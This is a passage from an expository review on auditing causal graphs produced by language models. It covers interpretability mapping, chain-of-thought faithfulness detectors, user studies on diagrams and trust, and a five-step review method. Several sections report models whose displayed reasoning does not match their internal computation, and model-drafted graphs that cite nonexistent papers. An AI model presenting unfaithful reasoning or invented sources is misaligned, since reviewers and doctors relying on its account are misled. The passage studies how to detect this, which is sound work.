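Different circuits may reflect the same reasoning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but can replace one another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a circuit from one version of a task often fails on another, which suggests the model sometimes uses more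 than one mechanism. A single graph of "how the model diagnoses" could therefore combine several mechanisms.

### When the mapping does the work

To say that a network follows a causal graph, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the graph's nodes. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if, under the mapping, interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task describes any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the network is big enough, each layer preserves all the information in the input, and each layer can produce every possible output.

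They also trained such mappings. In one task, a model completes a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate node, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible mapping, interchange interventions matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained language models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of objects are equal, a small random network matched more than 80% of the time.

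This is possible because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. A flexible mapping can unscramble the names, compute the answer and write back activations that produce it, so the mapping solves the task but the result is attributed to the network. In practice, one proposed algorithm for the equality task never scored much above 50%, which the researchers attribute to a mapping that was still too small.

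Simpler mappings are harder to abuse. Linear mappings, which rotate the activations, matched the algorithm well only as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues found that even these sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Networks also may not store information linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also find features that imitate a proposed variable by connecting causally unrelated things.

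Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but reply that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that were not used to find it. A contrived mapping is unlikely to do this. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply, because the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

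This reply suits an audit because it gives a reviewer something to check. Researchers can choose the mapping using one set of questions, then test it on another. They can also apply the same procedure to a random network to see how much of the score comes from the mapping. But two explanations could make the same predictions, so predicting new cases won't always single one out.

### Comparing an internal graph with a stated one

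Suppose a model gives pill → dizziness → falls as its reasoning, and researchers suppress its internal representation of dizziness, which they located using other questions. If this changes the answer but suppressing a representation of dry mouth does not, the result supports the stated graph. If suppressing dizziness has no effect but suppressing the representation of the doctor's suspicion reverses the answer, the result contradicts the graph. A null result by itself would be ambiguous, because the model may also store dizziness in a form the researchers did not find, or have a second set of neurons with the same function.

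Anthropic's study of addition informally compared Claude's schoolbook explanation with the two pathways inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automates a comparison for longer reasoning. The method traces the internal computation behind a few important words in each sentence and summarises it in a graph with one node per sentence. A second graph has a node for each sentence of the displayed reasoning. The method scores unfaithfulness by the distance between the two graphs, and the researchers report better results than earlier methods on four datasets.

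However, the arrows in these graphs aren't causal claims. In both graphs, they link each sentence to the next and to others with similar representations. Even the graph of the displayed reasoning comes from the model's activations, so the model stated neither graph. A high score may indicate a problem to a reviewer, but it doesn't identify a false arrow. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also compares how internal states and visible wording develop as the model reasons, and finds that their trends are more similar when the reasoning is faithful.

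Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, in which a model states a causal graph and researchers test each arrow against interventions inside the network. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues could use their method for an easier first step. They could ask each model to draw a graph of how it diagnoses migraine, then check whether its verdict changes when a rewrite removes a symptom in the graph and stays the same when a rewrite removes a symptom that isn't.

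## Evidence from human reviewers and practical use

Most reviewers can't run experiments inside a network, so a doctor or an inspector will look at the graph and decide whether to believe it. Only a few experiments have measured how well people make this judgment, and they used diagrams of calculations and arguments, or causal diagrams that the researchers drew themselves.

### Catching errors in a graph and in text

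Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of displaying solutions to school maths problems. Each of 125 students at American universities saw ten solutions in one format. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, and the students had to judge whether each solution was correct and point out any wrong step. One format was plain text, and the other three also had a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and, in most cases, buttons for moving through the steps.

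| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Reviewers were clearly more accurate with the graph than with plain text, but its advantage over the other interactive formats was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may come from the summary and the colours rather than the nodes and arrows. The time reviewers took did not differ significantly between pairs of formats.

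A student who rejected every solution would have got 90% of the verdicts right, which is better than any group did. The figures for finding the wrong step are stronger evidence, because a student can't locate an error just by assuming there is one. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The paper also gives the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, although the separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures.

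School maths is a favourable case because, unlike with a claim about a drug, everything a reviewer needs is on the screen.

### Where a graph helps and where it hurts

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the graph better in *Graphionale*. They had GPT-5.4 produce argument maps, in which an arrow means one statement supports or counts against another, and then turned each map into organised text with the same content. In the main experiment, 204 people each answered 15 questions, read an explanation for each question as a map or as text, and could then change their answers. For five of the questions, the explanation argued for a wrong answer. About half the participants got verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have visited a park, and the others got puzzles about patterns of shapes.

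On the verbal puzzles, people with maps accepted wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than people with text and corrected them 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the pattern puzzles, people with maps corrected wrong answers 23 points less often and rejected right ones 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the map made people translate shapes into statements when they needed to look at the picture.

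People preferred the format that worked less well for them. They found maps more demanding and less satisfying than text on the verbal puzzles, but more engaging and helpful on the pattern puzzles, where they also spent less time on each question (28 seconds with maps, 37 with text). User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a graph works as an audit tool.

A causal graph is closer to the verbal puzzles, so the result is mildly encouraging. But the share of good decisions on hard verbal questions rose by only 6 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. With the maps, people who enjoy effortful thinking had the largest drop in accepting wrong answers, but they also became more likely to reject right ones.

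The researchers chose a wrong answer and had the model argue for it, so the wrong explanations were rationalisations. The experiment shows that a map can help people spot a bad argument, but it doesn't test whether people can tell how a model reached its answer.

### Trust in wrong answers

Little direct evidence shows that a neat diagram makes people trust wrong answers. Wang and colleagues think this happened on the pattern puzzles, but the significant changes they list for those puzzles include people rejecting right answers more often, but not accepting wrong ones more often. People became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is different from becoming more trusting.

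Developers sometimes treat trust itself as the goal. *Vis-CoT* (2025), an evaluation of an editable reasoning graph, reports an average trust rating of 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for ordinary text. The higher rating is an improvement only if the answers deserved more trust. *ReTrace* (2025) claims that visualisations of reasoning calibrate trust "by revealing the real, iterative path to an answer", but the editing experiments give plenty of reason to doubt that the displayed text is the real path.

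Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied text explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by having people judge a model's answers to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and each condition had 25 participants.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
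| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the answering model's own reasoning text in 57% of cases. A causal graph drawn after the answer could be just as convincing as the one-sided argument.

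### Correct diagrams and worse decisions

Even a correct causal diagram can lead people to worse decisions. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new student could best avoid gaining weight. Of those given no extra information, 88.8% chose the best option, a healthy diet, compared with 80.1% of those shown a causal diagram based on standard guidance. Among people given the same information as text, 82.7% chose it. This was not significantly different from the diagram result, so the diagram format may not explain the worse choices.

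The diagram helped with a less familiar topic. On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, it raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without the condition. Among those with diabetes, the share fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but that group had only 23 people, too few to establish a decline.

In a further experiment, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 83% to 70% on the weight question, but rose from 42% to 69% on the diabetes question among people without diabetes. Their extra confidence was justified because the diagram was correct, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test an incorrect one. The people who gain most from a correct diagram may also be the least able to notice a false arrow.

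### What experts found in practice

In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, two population health researchers, Aziz and Brookhart (2025), had GPT-4o and o1 draft 15 causal graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease. Both models are now old. The researchers compared the graphs with the seven factors in a standard risk score and looked up the papers the models cited. Seven graphs included six of the factors, and none included race. In one set of three graphs, 6 of the 31 cited papers didn't exist.

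Checking the graphs against the outside list revealed an omission that all 15 shared, which comparing them with one another could not have revealed. However, the score predicts disease and doesn't specify causes, and the review criteria did not include whether each arrow was true.

The conference abstract *Enhancing Causal Discovery in Chronic Diseases* describes a stricter comparison. Its system combines patient data with several language models, and the researchers compared the resulting graph with a reference DAG based on published studies and expert consensus. The reference DAG contained 94% of the system's links if direction is ignored. With direction included, 74% of the system's arrows were correct, and the system found only half of the arrows in the reference DAG. The abstract's conclusion about "scalable and reliable" graph construction goes well beyond what these figures support.

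Experts also disagree with one another. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, six specialists rated model-written scenarios, answers and explanations about HIV drugs at 3.4 out of 5 on average. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.54 for questions about association, 0.46 for those about interventions and 0.33 for those about what would have happened otherwise, which depend most on causal judgement.

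Checking whether a text expresses a causal link is a narrower task, but it still takes work. For *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical raters each checked 150 patient stories for 20 possible arrows, making 3,000 judgements each. They did not have to decide whether the arrows were true of a real patient. Their agreement on how prominent the arrows were was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

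Some evaluators deliberately limit what an arrow means. When Causal Map codes interviews, with or without AI, an arrow records only that a particular person said one thing influenced another, according to the company's *Task 2* (2025). The company doesn't code the strength of a link, because interviewees rarely state it and analysts rarely agree on it. It leaves the evaluator to judge whether the claim is true. *Task 2* describes the company's method and doesn't measure its accuracy, but a reviewer can check such an arrow by reading the interview.

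*An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the auditor. The prototype gives ChatGPT a causal network one arrow at a time and prompts it to comment on direction, common causes and mediators. Charts summarise the comments, and a human analyst decides what to change. Its successor, *CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025), has GPT-4 answer ten questions about each pair of variables, runs each question ten times and keeps the most common rating. GPT-4 can also estimate the strength of links that have no data, and a reviewer could easily mistake those estimates for measurements.

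This arrangement makes sense for a network inferred from data, because the model adds knowledge from outside that data. It is a weaker check on a graph that a language model generated. In the sleep study by Shaposhnyk and colleagues, the outputs of two models supported an arrow from physical activity to sleep quality, but the arrow was not statistically significant when the researchers fitted the graph to data. That doesn't prove the arrow false, but the second model's output had not flagged any problem with it.

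### Choosing which arrows to read

The model-built graphs of hospital cases in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) have 14 variables and 21 arrows on average. A specialist could review 21 arrows, but 14 variables make 91 pairs, so the specialist would also have to consider about 70 pairs with no arrow.

Larger graphs quickly become hard to read. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a graph display for long reasoning texts and tried it with 16 people, who rated it highly for locating errors. The study had no comparison group. One participant complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

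The system also flags suspicious steps automatically. In a test on 13 reasoning texts, it caught 80% of the wrong steps on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A reviewer who read only the flagged steps would therefore spend most of their effort checking correct ones.

Checking a random sample takes less work and still gives an estimate of overall quality. For *C²DLM* (2025), two people checked 50 randomly chosen examples, 7.3% of the dataset. Two examples had no usable graph, and the causal links in the rest scored 93.4%, with half marks for partly correct or incomplete causes. But a sample can miss many errors in a very large graph. If a reviewer checks 50 random arrows and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. In the DEMOCRITUS graph with 57,390 relations, that rate would mean more than 3,000 false relations.

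Sampling also won't show whether the arrows behind a particular prescription are sound. To check them, the reviewer should work backwards from the answer through the arrows it depends on, then look for missing common causes. The reviewer should choose which arrows to check, because a system that hides branches or ranks arrows by importance may hide the ones that matter.

### A review in five steps

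A reviewer could apply the five audit tests to a small graph, or to the relevant part of a large one, as follows:

1. **Omissions.** Before looking at the graph, list the causes you expect and add an outside list, such as a clinical risk score. Note anything in the question that might have swayed the model, such as the doctor's suspicion. Then compare the lists with the graph.
2. **Stability.** Have the system rebuild the graph from several rewordings of the question, and mark the arrows that disappear or reverse.
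3. **Dependence.** Change an arrow that should alter the answer and see whether it does. Restore the arrow, remove the doctor's remark from the question and run the system again.
4. **Truth.** Look for evidence from outside the model for each arrow that the answer depends on, and open the cited papers. If there are suitable data, test the independences that the graph implies. Record what supports each arrow.
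5. **Checkability.** Give an independent reviewer a copy with a few false arrows added and a few well-supported ones removed, and count how many of the changes that person finds.

These steps come from separate lines of research and have not been tested as a combined procedure. The stability and dependence tests require access to the system. Someone who has only a printed graph can investigate the claims in it about the pill, but not whether the model used the graph to reach its answer.
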